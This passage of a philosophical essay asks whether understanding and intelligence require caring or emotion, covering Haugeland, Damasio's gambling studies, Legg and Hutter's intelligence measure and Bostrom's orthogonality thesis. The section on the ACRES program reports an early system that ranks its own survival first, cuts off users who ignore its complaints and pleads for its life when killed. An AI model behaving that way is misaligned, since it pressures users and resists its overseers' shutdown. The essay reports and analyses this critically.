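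So for Haugeland, "giving a damn" had become a condition for thinking about objects as well as for getting jokes. He had also become more pessimistic about machines. In 1979 he said that nothing could matter to them because they lacked personality "at present". In 2006 he was "quite confident" that computational machines could not take responsibility, because people can refuse to follow a rule when they think they ought to, whereas a computer can't refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. But a person who refuses may also be following a higher-priority rule, called conscience. Haugeland called this idea absurd and even vile, but that is a weak argument against it.

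The example of science supports less than Haugeland wanted, because it shows only that somebody has to care whether theories match observations, not that every instrument and assistant in a laboratory has to. A program that flags every conflict between a theory and the data would be useful even if only the scientists cared about the conflicts. Haugeland could reply that the program's findings would then be about cells or stars only in the derivative sense, like the thermometer's readings. That may be so, but the program could still make correct findings that no scientist had made.

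### What McCarthy wrote

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, drafted a review of John Haugeland's 1985 book. McCarthy (1986), *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (the spelling is his), began as a page of notes on 18 December. The drafts of 25 January and 8 February 1987 opened by saying that Haugeland had got the "very idea" of AI essentially correct. By 6 March McCarthy had changed his mind, and the draft opened "Alas, John Haugeland has got the *Very Idea* wrong", though he still thought the book was excellent.

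None of these drafts mentions caring or ego involvement. McCarthy mainly complained that Haugeland treated AI as a branch of biology that studies how people think. McCarthy saw it as a branch of computer science that studies how a machine should decide how to achieve goals with limited information and computing power. He compared it to linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints. He also complained that Haugeland left out expert systems and the use of formal logic to represent knowledge.

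A few of McCarthy's remarks do bear on understanding. Haugeland had written that manipulating symbols can't be reasoning unless the manipulator pays attention to what the symbols mean, and McCarthy asked whether a pocket calculator pays such attention. He also warned of an infinite regress. If a reasoner has to grasp a rule before it can take a step, it will need another rule for applying that one, and so on, so "at some point the logic must be built into the machinery". This argument works against anyone who requires understanding at every level, but not against Haugeland's existential holism, which requires only that the reader as a whole care about something.

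In a note on page 242, McCarthy wrote that simulation is often neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding another system. We can know that someone will never do a certain thing, or that he will try to achieve his goals, without simulating him. This comes close to Edelson's objection about simulation, though McCarthy didn't apply it to emotions. He discussed the chemistry of emotions elsewhere, suggesting that the quantity of hormones might determine some human decisions. If it does, a programmer could add a digital simulation of the hormones, unless the processes were too extensive to simulate economically.

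He was bluntest about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He didn't want to use it to define intelligence, but he thought that anyone who denies intelligence to a machine that can pretend to be a person has "a non-empirical criterion", and that it is hard to continue a scientific discussion with them. In 1987 no machine could do this, so the remark had no practical consequences for either side.

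### Lemelin's defence

Language models have since made the question practical. In the *Continental Philosophy Review*, Lemelin conceded that they appear to meet the conditions for every kind of holism on Haugeland's list except the existential one. When he asked ChatGPT about the raincoat sentence, it answered that the coat was wet, because otherwise the sentence would give no clear reason for leaving it in the bath. Researchers who ran the Winograd Schema Challenge, a contest that uses ambiguous pronouns like the "it" in that sentence, now accept that models have beaten it, although critics doubt that it ever tested common sense. Lemelin saw no sign of a principled limit on what such models can output.

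He still thinks they don't understand anything, and he draws his reason from Martin Heidegger, about whom Haugeland wrote a good deal in later life. Heidegger used "care" for the way human beings exist, which covers much more than worry or affection. A person starts from circumstances she didn't choose, is absorbed in whatever is around her, and acts in light of what she might become. Her own life is therefore always an issue for her, and other things make sense to her within it. Lemelin's example is a biologist studying cell division. She can't draw the boundaries of a cell wherever she likes, because they have to fit her observations and meet the standards of her discipline. Doing this well matters to her because of who she is trying to be.

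She can lose more than her biological life. Haugeland asked who you are, professionally, if your specialty dies. For Lemelin, caring means living with the possibility that your whole way of making sense of things could fail and need replacing. This separates his argument from those that tie caring to metabolism.

Lemelin matches each kind of holism with a part of care. Fixed rules go with the present, inherited common sense with the past, and the reader's anticipation of a plot with the future. The scheme is a bit too neat, because in Haugeland's own example a chess move makes sense only in light of earlier moves, which sounds more like the past.

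Lemelin's contrast between "additive" and "transformative" views of understanding is more important. He adapted the terms from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who used them to compare human and animal perception. On an additive view, people and machines share an ability to process language, and a machine might need only more data, another module or perhaps a sense of self. On a transformative view, caring changes the ability itself. Lemelin denies that people and machines both read but in different ways, as many people would say birds and aeroplanes both fly. In his view, a person who reads the rat story and a model that processes it are exercising different capacities, even if they produce the same German.

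This would explain why Haugeland didn't regard existential holism as another benchmark for engineers to pass. It also makes his view much harder to test, because if caring changes the capacity without necessarily changing the output, no translation can be evidence against it.

Lemelin supports the view mainly with Haugeland's later work on responsibility, and borrows Boyle's distinction without relying on Boyle's argument for it. He is inconsistent about what behaviour shows. He thinks good answers don't show that a model understands, but he writes of the "demonstrated indifference" of models to the stakes of what they say, and cites a lawsuit by a mother who says a chatbot led her son to kill himself. A terrible conversation may well be evidence that nothing mattered to the chatbot, but then a conversation in which a model notices that a user is in danger and gets him to call for help should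 be at least weak evidence that something did matter to it.

### Arguments from what models lack

Cappelen and Dever (2025) take nearly the opposite position in *Going Whole Hog*. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with understanding, beliefs and desires. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, then use connections between mental abilities to argue that it has the rest. They deny that people who describe ChatGPT this way are speaking loosely or pretending.

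Cappelen and Dever think that many sceptics rely on poor arguments. Some sceptics describe how a model works and conclude that it is "just" autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is still worth a hundred dollars. Other sceptics point to silly mistakes, but children also make things up and wander off in the middle of a conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

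Haugeland's argument doesn't depend on either of these. It belongs to a type that Cappelen and Dever call a "game of lacks", in which the sceptic claims that understanding requires something the model lacks and concludes that the model doesn't understand. Cappelen and Dever discuss eight supposed requirements, including a body, pleasure, wellbeing and intentionality that is not merely derived. One can answer by denying that understanding requires the missing thing or that the model lacks it. A bolder answer, which they call "bootstrapping", is that if we already know that the model understands, and understanding requires caring, then we can conclude that the model cares.

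The bootstrapping argument is logically valid, but a weak starting observation can't support its conclusion. Everyone can agree that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, in the sense that it interprets the question correctly and answers it. It is much less obvious that it understands the rat story in the sense that interested Haugeland. Concluding from the easy case that the model has a self-image to protect changes the meaning of "understands" partway through the argument.

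Their preference for starting with observations is still sound for most language. We can be more confident that a model has understood a request to move a meeting to Thursday than of any theory about what understanding requires. If Haugeland's theory implies that the model understood nothing, that is some reason to doubt it. Lemelin would answer that the everyday observation already assumes an additive view, by using one word for two different capacities.

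In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) find that disputes like this one are starkly polarised and that researchers don't agree on how to settle them. They attribute this partly to researchers using words like "understanding" differently, and partly to unstated assumptions about which evidence counts. They too reject inferring a model's abilities from how it was trained. A model that learned by predicting the next token may do far more than predict tokens, and developers then train it further for other purposes. But they are more cautious than Cappelen and Dever about relying on observations of what models do, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

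### If a machine translates the story correctly

Millière and Buckner's caution applies to Haugeland's examples. The rat story has been in print since 1979, and lecturers have put it online with the explanation about "sheepish". If a model picks the word that means "bashful", the explanation may have been in its training data. A better test would use new stories, in pairs that differ in one respect. Suppose that in a second version the woman is a street magician who planned the incident and only acts sheepish for the crowd. A translator who understands the story will see that she isn't embarrassed, and may choose a word that makes this clear to the reader.

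Researchers could also look inside the model. Millière and Buckner describe experiments on sentences beginning "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb must agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from the network's activations, the model made more agreement errors, which showed that it had been using that information. Researchers could also erase information about embarrassment and see whether the German gets worse. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion vectors in Claude, so there is probably such information to erase.

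Suppose that a model passes all of this. Four claims then conflict:

- A machine that reliably handles such stories, including new ones, understands them.
- Understanding such stories requires caring about who one is.
- The machine doesn't care about anything.
- The machine reliably handles such stories.

In 1979 Haugeland could accept every claim on the list except the last, because no machine came close. Now we may have to reject one of the others. Lemelin rejects the link between performance and understanding. Someone who uses bootstrapping concludes that the machine cares. Edelson would have rejected the requirement of caring.

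Haugeland's remark about the translator was a prediction about what a system without a sense of self could do. So correct performance would refute him only if there were also good evidence that nothing matters to the machine. Without that evidence, he could say that the machine must have acquired a self that matters to it. In the 2006 interview he also contrasted his argument with Searle's Chinese room, which aims to show that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese even if its answers were perfect. Haugeland said that he had pointed to the actual failure of the language programs of his time and tried to explain it. If such programs stop failing, their success needs an explanation too.

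Lemelin's version avoids this problem, but it is close to Searle's in holding that even perfect answers would not be enough for understanding. That makes it mostly a claim about what should count as understanding. The claim may be worth arguing about, but it gives us no reason to expect a bad translation.

The stories support a more modest conclusion. Somebody who has never felt embarrassed, if there is such a person, could know who gets embarrassed, by what, and what they do next. He could pick the right German word and explain the joke. He would not wince when the jeans came down, so he would have to infer what the rest of us notice by wincing. This might make him slower or less reliable with a kind of embarrassment that nobody had written about yet, which we can test. He might also not know what embarrassment is like, but we don't usually require that for understanding a story. Someone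 who has heard a joke ten times still understands it, even if it no longer amuses him.

Haugeland could object that the person who has heard the joke ten times was amused once and can still be amused by other jokes. This is true, and because all ordinary human readers care about something, they can't settle whether understanding requires having something at stake. A language model might be the first reader we could test the claim on, if we could independently establish whether it cares.

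His later argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the translation. The old man with pneumonia might tell a hospital interpreter, in German, that he wants no more needles. She could translate this correctly and still ask him whether he means the injections or the whole treatment, because she would have to live with having misled his doctor. A model could learn to ask the same question at the same moment, but if it got the answer wrong, the hospital would have to find a person to take responsibility.

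## Whether choosing well requires emotion

When the interpreter asked the old man what he meant by "no more needles," she picked one question out of hundreds. She could have asked whether he was warm enough or how he spelled his surname. She had only a few seconds, so she didn't go through a list. Something drew her attention to the one ambiguity that could change what happened to him.

Anyone who has to act in real time faces the same problem, and it leads to a practical argument that intelligence needs emotion:

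1. An agent with limited time can't consider every fact and every option.
2. So something has to tell it what is relevant and urgent before it has thought the matter through.
3. In people, emotion does this.
4. So an agent without emotion would choose badly.

The claim about limited time is hard to dispute, and it seems to follow that something must direct attention. Whether emotion does this in people is a question for psychologists and neurologists. But even if it does, the conclusion about agents in general also needs the premise that nothing else could direct attention. The work of people who tried to write programs that do this is helpful here, because they had to specify what directing attention involves.

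### Simon's interrupt

The psychologist Ulric Neisser had written that human thinking never entirely loses its connection with feelings and that almost everything people do serves several motives at once, while computer programs had no feelings and seemed to have only one goal. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Herbert Simon (1967), one of the founders of AI, agreed that this was a real gap and tried to fill it. To explain human behaviour, he modelled a person as a processor that does roughly one thing at a time.

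Such a processor breaks a main goal into steps, and those into smaller steps. To walk to the 1400 block, for example, it repeats "walk the length of a block" and "cross an intersection" until it arrives. Simon thought it could still meet several needs by putting them in a queue. He thought it could also build several requirements into one goal, as a gentleman does when he dresses for dinner and eats roast beef he has paid for, instead of just filling his stomach.

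The processor also needs rules for when to stop working on something. It can stop when it has succeeded, or when the result is good enough, which Simon called "satisficing". It can also stop when it has used up a certain amount of time, which he called "impatience", or when it has tried a set of methods and they have all failed, which he called "discouragement". But a programmer can write either of these last two rules in a line or two of code.

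A queue works only if everything in it can wait. If a car comes round the corner while you are crossing an intersection, you have to react immediately. So Simon added an interrupt system. One part monitors for anything urgent while the main program runs, and another sets the program aside when something urgent occurs. He thought three kinds of thing trigger it in people: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and memories or thoughts that make us anxious.

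Simon connected this system with emotion because the things that interrupt us also tend to rouse the body and produce feelings. The theory explains why practice reduces emotion. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but a practised cyclist can balance and talk at the same time, so he is interrupted less and feels less emotion. The theory may also explain why we get so emotional about other people, who are the most unpredictable part of our surroundings. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict what they will do.

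The theory also answered an objection to earlier psychologists, who had described emotions as motives without explaining how they differ from other motives. Scarantino, in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, suggests reading Simon as saying that emotional motives differ from others in being too urgent to put off.

But Simon left out most of what people ordinarily mean by emotion. He distinguished the interruption from bodily arousal and from feeling, and wrote that he would largely ignore everything except the interruption. He also admitted that his theory probably didn't cover the emotion of listening to music. Nobody thinks a lift is frightened when a smoke alarm makes it drop its passengers' requests and go to the ground floor, yet it has a simple interrupt system.

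### A nursemaid with too many babies

Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher who worked on AI, developed Simon's idea with Monica Croucher in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981). They described emotions as complex processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. For example, an event that fulfils or violates one motive can disturb what a person is doing to satisfy another. They argued that understanding emotions requires studying how a whole mind fits together.

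Sloman described a test case in an unpublished note in 1986, the year of Edelson's paper, and Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) worked it out in detail in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*. A robot nursemaid looks after robot babies in a nursery surrounded by ditches. The babies can fall into a ditch, fall ill or run out of battery, and they start hitting one another when an area gets crowded. The nursemaid stays outside and plans, sending instructions to simple robot nannies that move among the babies and report problems. The nursemaid can't think about everything at once, and the babies keep moving while it plans.

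Each report has an intensity, a number the sender calculates by a simple rule. A report about a baby near a ditch becomes more intense as the baby gets closer to the edge. The intensity of a report about a missing baby depends on the baby's age and how long ago anyone last saw it. Intensity is the basis for what Sloman called "insistence", a quick estimate of how important and urgent a motive is. A filter blocks motives that are not insistent enough, and it becomes stricter when the nursemaid is busy with something important.

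In their example, the nursemaid notices at time 12 that Area 2 contains four babies, one more than is safe. This produces a motive with an intensity of 3. At time 14 a nanny reports a baby with a low battery, which produces a motive with an intensity of 4. The nursemaid has a nanny carry one baby out of Area 2 and then starts planning what to do about the battery. It is still planning at time 16 when its monitoring, which runs alongside the planning, detects that one of the older babies is missing. The resulting motive, with an intensity of 5, gets through the filter, and the planning stops.

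The nursemaid asks every nanny for a view of its area and plans to send out a search party if the baby is still missing a little later. Then it returns to the battery problem. It tells one nanny to take the baby that needs recharging to the recharging point in Area 4, and another to move a different baby out of Area 4 to make room. When the missing baby still hasn't turned up, the nursemaid sends a nanny to the one section it hasn't checked. Meanwhile, another baby's battery is running low, and the nursemaid is paying no attention to it.

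Such neglect is hard to avoid in a design like this. A filter that weighed each motive properly would use up the time it was supposed to save, so it has to be quick, and it will sometimes block a motive that matters or let through one that doesn't.

Now suppose the nursemaid has sent out the search party and can do nothing more for the missing baby. The signal's intensity keeps rising the longer the baby is out of sight, so the signal gets through the filter again and again. Each time, the planning about batteries has to stop and restart, and we would call these repeated interruptions worry if they happened to a parent.

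Sloman thought that in emotional states, some thoughts and motives tend to get past the filter and take over a person's attention, even after the person has considered and rejected them. Beaudoin and Sloman gave the example of someone in love, whose thoughts about the other person tend to interrupt everything else, though a demanding enough task may keep them out. This improves on Simon's account, because telephones and colleagues interrupt people all day without making them emotional. Beaudoin and Sloman also pointed out that people can change their plans without emotion when something very important is at stake.

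Beaudoin was still writing the program in 1991, so the nursery shows what a design would have to do, not how well a working system did it. It still makes the practical argument much more precise. The nursemaid needs several motives, a way to estimate their urgency, a filter and the ability to drop a plan, but not the worry, which arises when these parts interact badly.

### Concerns

The designers gave the nursemaid its priorities. In his 1986 book *The Emotions*, the Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda traced a person's priorities to what he called "concerns". OFAI's *Appraisal theory of emotions* describes concerns as dispositions to desire that a situation occur or not occur, which stay inactive while things remain within reasonable bounds. You may go for weeks without consciously wanting your daughter to be safe, until her school rings in the middle of the morning. According to Frijda, the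 mind constantly checks events against its concerns. When it finds a match, it produces a tendency to act, which can take priority over whatever the person was doing. He called this priority "control precedence".

Frijda and Swagerman (1987), in *Can computers feel?*, built these ideas into a program called ACRES, which answered questions from a database. Moffat, Frijda and Phaf, in *Analysis of a model of emotions*, listed some of its concerns in order of importance:

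- preserving its own life
- fast input
- accurate input
- varied input
- answering the user's questions
- turning the debugging display on or off

In a sample session, the user paused between commands and repeatedly typed the command for turning off debugging. The program printed complaints in capital letters about the waiting and the lack of variety. When the user asked for its last emotion, it listed self-hatred at 89%, anger at 88% and disgust at 79%. A user who ignores the complaints gradually loses access to the database. The user has to type "kill" twice to end the session, and after the first time the program prints a plea for its life.

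Users seemed to type faster because of the complaints. But Moffat and colleagues also found that ACRES could be angry one minute and happy the next, because it had almost no memory. If someone typed the same thing repeatedly but quickly, the program praised the speed and scolded the monotony at the same time. Its creators had also separated emotional from unemotional concerns with an arbitrary cut-off, counting the four highest-ranked as emotional. Beaudoin and Sloman similarly objected that Frijda's theory as a whole was really a theory of motivation.

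ACRES therefore had concerns in Frijda's sense, but they were a ranked list, which gives us no reason to think that being switched off mattered to the program. The word "concern" suggests caring, and a person's concerns usually involve it, but the part of a concern that sets priorities can exist without caring.

### Elliot and the four decks

The programs show that one can describe priorities and interruptions without mentioning feelings. They don't show that people can choose well without feelings in real life, which is much messier than a database or a nursery with four nannies. The best-known evidence that feelings are necessary comes from people with brain damage.

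The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had a good job and a family before surgeons removed a brain tumour, along with frontal tissue it had damaged. Afterwards he still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, went into business with a disreputable partner and ended up bankrupt. His marriage broke down, and later a second one did too. He talked about all this calmly, and said subjects that had once stirred strong feelings in him no longer did. In the laboratory he could think of plenty of sensible ways to handle a social problem, but then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

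Elliot's case resembles those of other people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the middle of the front of the brain. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, people with this damage keep average intelligence and memory but make decisions against their own long-term interests, which researchers call "future myopia".

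Damasio explained it with the somatic marker hypothesis, which *Unconscious knowledge* describes as the scientific version of "gut feeling". When something turns out badly, the brain stores a link between the situation and the bodily state that came with it. A similar situation later triggers the same kind of emotion, either through a change in the body or through a shortcut in the brain that bypasses the body. For example, if a man with a business proposal seems plausible but makes you uneasy, you don't spend much time studying his figures. Elliot felt no such unease, so he would have had to reason his way through every proposal.

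To test this, Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues designed the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how the decks differ. Every card wins something, and some also carry a penalty. The payoffs work out like this:

| Ten cards from | Winnings | Penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deck A or B | $1,000 | $1,250 | Loss of $250 |
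| Deck C or D | $500 | $250 | Gain of $250 |

Healthy players on average drifted towards C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B. In a later version, the researchers measured how much the players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, and according to the researchers this started before the players could say what was wrong with it. The patients didn't show this reaction. Some of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

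If this is right, it supports the practical argument fairly well. The healthy players seem to have had a bodily warning before they had worked out the reason for it, and the patients lacked that warning and lost money.

### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland doubted that the healthy players had known so little. The original researchers had asked open-ended questions about what players knew and felt about the game. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* recounts that Maia and McClelland thought these questions were too vague to reveal everything a player knew. They wrote a new questionnaire that asked players to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average net result, its average wins and losses, and the number of losses to expect in ten cards.

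When asked these questions, players who were choosing well could nearly always say enough about the decks to explain their choices, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge. They might have been sweating because they already knew that a deck was bad, in which case they need not have learned anything from the sweating.

This result removes the most striking part of the evidence, that people's bodies seemed to react to the bad decks before they knew which decks were bad. It doesn't show that emotion played no part, because people can know that a deck is bad and also feel uneasy about it. It also doesn't explain the patients' choices, since Maia and McClelland tested healthy people. If anything, it makes the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them more puzzling.

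One explanation is that the patients with ventromedial damage couldn't unlearn a habit. The early cards in A and B pay well and the heavy penalties come later, so a player who first likes these decks has to change their mind. Psychologists call this reversal learning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested the idea in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the penalties appeared early. The patients then did about as well as healthy players, which suggests they could learn to avoid a bad deck if it hadn't looked good at first.

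In *Proper Embodiment*, Stapleton (2011) discusses reversal learning and perseveration (continuing with a response that no longer works) as alternatives to somatic markers, and concludes that Damasio's evidence doesn't justify his somatic marker hypothesis. But Stapleton also thinks that Damasio separated emotion and cognition too sharply, and that bodily processes are part of human thinking throughout. Some of the support for this view comes from simulated robots whose controllers use virtual gases to spread signals. These gases are a little like the simulated hormones that McCarthy imagined, and they suggest that a programmer could add at least some of these processes without knowing whether the robot feels anything.

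Other critics dispute the role Damasio gives the body. He wrote about a squirrel that sees a cat, gets a jolt from its body and runs, without weighing its options. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) regards this as a weakened version of a nineteenth-century theory and considers the evidence against an important role for bodily responses rather overwhelming. The example is also odd because the squirrel's brain has to recognise the cat as a threat before the body can react, and it isn't obvious why the brain should then need the body's response. Damasio's shortcut that bypasses the body partly answers this, but the more often the brain uses the shortcut, the less the body matters.

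The gambling task has two further problems, according to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (2015). It is unclear whether the emotions come before or after the choices, and healthy players' strategies vary a lot, which makes normal performance harder to define. Defenders reply that these problems don't refute the hypothesis and that other evidence, such as brain imaging and drug studies, supports it. They add that somatic markers don't have to be unconscious or replace reasoning. This is a fair reading of Damasio, but it makes the task much less useful for the practical argument. If feeling, knowledge and reasoning normally work together, the task can't show that feeling does something that knowledge and reasoning couldn't do alone.

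### Needed mechanisms and their side effects

Sloman thought the inference from the patients was faulty even if the experiments were sound. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), he wrote that people conclude that intelligence requires emotion because damage to the frontal lobes impairs both. But both might depend on some common mechanism, without either depending on the other.

Sloman was just as annoyed with people who cited his own paper. Many readers took *Why robots will have emotions* to mean that intelligent robots need emotions. Sloman and Croucher had argued only that the mechanisms such robots need would make emotional states possible. He had already tried to make this clear in a 1990 Usenet post, *Emotions*, writing that these mechanisms "INCIDENTALLY are capable of generating emotional states" (his capitals).

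A hospital that needs to reach a doctor at night gives her a pager. It can also wake her for a wrong number, and on a bad night it may wake her so often that she can't treat anyone properly. The hospital has to accept this risk because it needs the pager, even though it doesn't need the bad nights themselves.

Even sympathetic readers disagreed with Sloman about whether choosing well requires emotion. The philosopher Margaret Boden, commenting on a 1996 paper by Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, praised its message that emotions, "as controlling and scheduling mechanisms", are essential to any complex intelligent system with conflicting motives. Beaudoin, writing as luccogzest, quotes her approvingly in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, but describes the emotional state itself as an emergent consequence of such a system. Boden used "emotion" for the control mechanisms and Sloman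 used it for the state that emerges from the system, so they could have agreed about every part of the design.

Sloman thought this sort of confusion was very common. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, then intelligence requires emotion, but only in the trivial sense that nobody acts without wanting something. Hume recognized this without evidence from patients. If "emotion" means one part of the mind disrupting another, then intelligence doesn't require emotion and is often hindered by it. Sloman thought a general preference for saving effort and the fear of a stampeding herd were too different for both to count as emotions, though a broader word such as "affect" could cover them.

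This argument is convincing as far as it goes, but it leaves out what Damasio was talking about. The unease you feel about the plausible businessman is a quick evaluation, learned from experience, that saves you from thinking about most of your options. It is more specific than a general preference, and it doesn't disrupt your thinking. Someone could accept everything Sloman says about disruption and still hold that intelligence needs evaluations like these.

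Choosing well probably requires quick estimates of which options are promising, but those estimates don't have to be feelings. Modern chess programs use a neural network to estimate how promising a position is, and then spend little time on lines that look bad. The network learned to make these estimates from a huge number of positions, and they often can't be turned into reasons that a player could state. They steer the program away from bad lines in roughly the way Damasio thought unease steers people away from bad business proposals. A defender of Damasio could object that chess has fixed rules and a clear result, while Elliot had to deal with marriage and office politics. Good estimates are much harder to learn in those situations, but that doesn't explain why a felt estimate would be better than an unfelt one with the same content.

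Elliot's afternoon with the documents is also a poor fit for Simon's theory of emotion. Elliot couldn't stop comparing ways of filing, which is different from failing to notice an emergency. In Simon's model, stopping rules prevent this, and Simon described those rules before he discussed emotion. Boredom or irritation may make people stop, and perhaps Elliot no longer felt enough of either, but a program can use a clock to decide when to stop.

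Sloman thought that feeling an emotion required self-monitoring as well as the mechanisms of emotion, and that nausea or being startled would also require a body like ours or a simulation of one. But he thought a nearly bodiless intelligence with the right architecture could be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed. Damasio gave the body a much larger role and later proposed building robots that regulate their own bodies.

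So the practical argument shows that the hospital's treatment program needs priorities and a way to interrupt itself. If the old man's oxygen level suddenly drops while the program is comparing antibiotics, it has to stop and call someone. It also needs a quick way to judge which of a thousand readings are worth examining, and a rule for when to stop examining them. These requirements are demanding, and a program that got them wrong could kill him. But the cases of Elliot and the card players give us no reason to think the program would call sooner if the falling number frightened it.

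## Whether having goals amounts to caring

The treatment program calls for help when the old man's oxygen falls because its designers made low oxygen count as bad. That gives it a goal, and many AI researchers have thought that an intelligent machine needs no other motivation. Allen Newell, a founder of the field, defined intelligence as the ability to use knowledge to pursue goals.

Carbonell (1982), in *Where Do Goals Come From*, wanted programs built on this idea to generate goals, as people do. The existing programs did nothing until somebody outside gave them a goal, then pursued it single-mindedly and went back to idling whether or not they had succeeded. People get goals from hunger, jealousy, the rules of their society and sometimes long thought about which career to follow. But Newell's definition doesn't require a program to generate its own goals, so a program can have any degree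 of intelligence even if all its goals come from someone else.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known attempt to make this view precise is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They summed up expert definitions of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They allowed that something without a goal might be intelligent, but said that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would make no practical difference.

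Legg and Hutter then needed a way to tell any agent, including one without language, what its goal is. Animal trainers do this with food. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a number between 0 and 1, called the reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but reward can be given for anything, such as winning at chess or getting out of a maze. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two 50-cent coins will show and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing two earns 25. A good player would also notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

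The measure adds up how well the agent does in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence.
- μ is one environment, such as the coin game, including its rule for giving out rewards.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
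- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked does better, since it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The score is also impossible to calculate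 exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from outside the agent. This is the part that bears on caring, and none of these problems affects it. They knew it was artificial, since when you touch something hot, the pain is in you and not in the stove. They wrote that a more accurate framework would have a separate "goal system" that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent. But they made the reward part of the environment so that the agent couldn't control it. Otherwise, a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compared to taking drugs.

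The agent therefore doesn't choose what counts as success. A brilliant creature that ignored the rewards because it had concerns of its own would get a low score, much as a bored child may do badly on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter's measure can't show that intelligence is independent of caring, because that independence is built into its definition. It does show that one can define a very general kind of intelligence without mentioning caring. Legg and Hutter likewise thought that understanding mattered only if it changed how well the agent performed.

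### Reversing the values

Suppose the treatment program must choose among three drugs. It assigns recovery a value of 10, a long illness 4 and death 0. For each drug, it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Then somebody reverses the values by subtracting each from 10, so recovery is worth 0, a long illness 6 and death 10.

| Drug | Recovery | Long illness | Death | Original score | Reversed score |
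|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10% | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| C | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.2 | 7.8 |

The program used to recommend drug A and now recommends drug C. Its medical knowledge, probabilities and arithmetic are unchanged, and it is just as good at finding the deadliest drug as it was at finding the best one. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the same agent has moved to an environment that rewards different things.

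In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hume allowed only two ways in which a passion can be unreasonable. It can rest on a false belief, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there, or it can lead someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Hume famously wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. By this standard, the reversed program makes no error of reasoning, even though it is monstrous.

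Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied a similar idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal, a goal it pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thought simple goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values, and he didn't claim that it would be easy to give a machine whatever goal we choose.

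The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a clever machine that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay clever for long. *General purpose intelligence*, which defends the thesis, concedes that goals like wanting to be stupid make it false if taken literally.

Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Even if some beliefs can, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever acquiring them.

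The thesis concerns which goals an intelligent system can have and leaves open whether it cares about them. Bostrom wrote of machines that would "care instrumentally" about surviving, because surviving would help them achieve their goals. He seems to have meant only that they would act to survive. The reversed program likewise acts to bring about deaths, but nothing in the table suggests that it would enjoy them.

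### Whether reason can show what is worth wanting

Many philosophers think, contrary to Hume, that a preference can be irrational even if it involves no false belief. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, though the man has no false belief. Bostrom left the question open because his thesis requires only that such a man could still be superb at planning.

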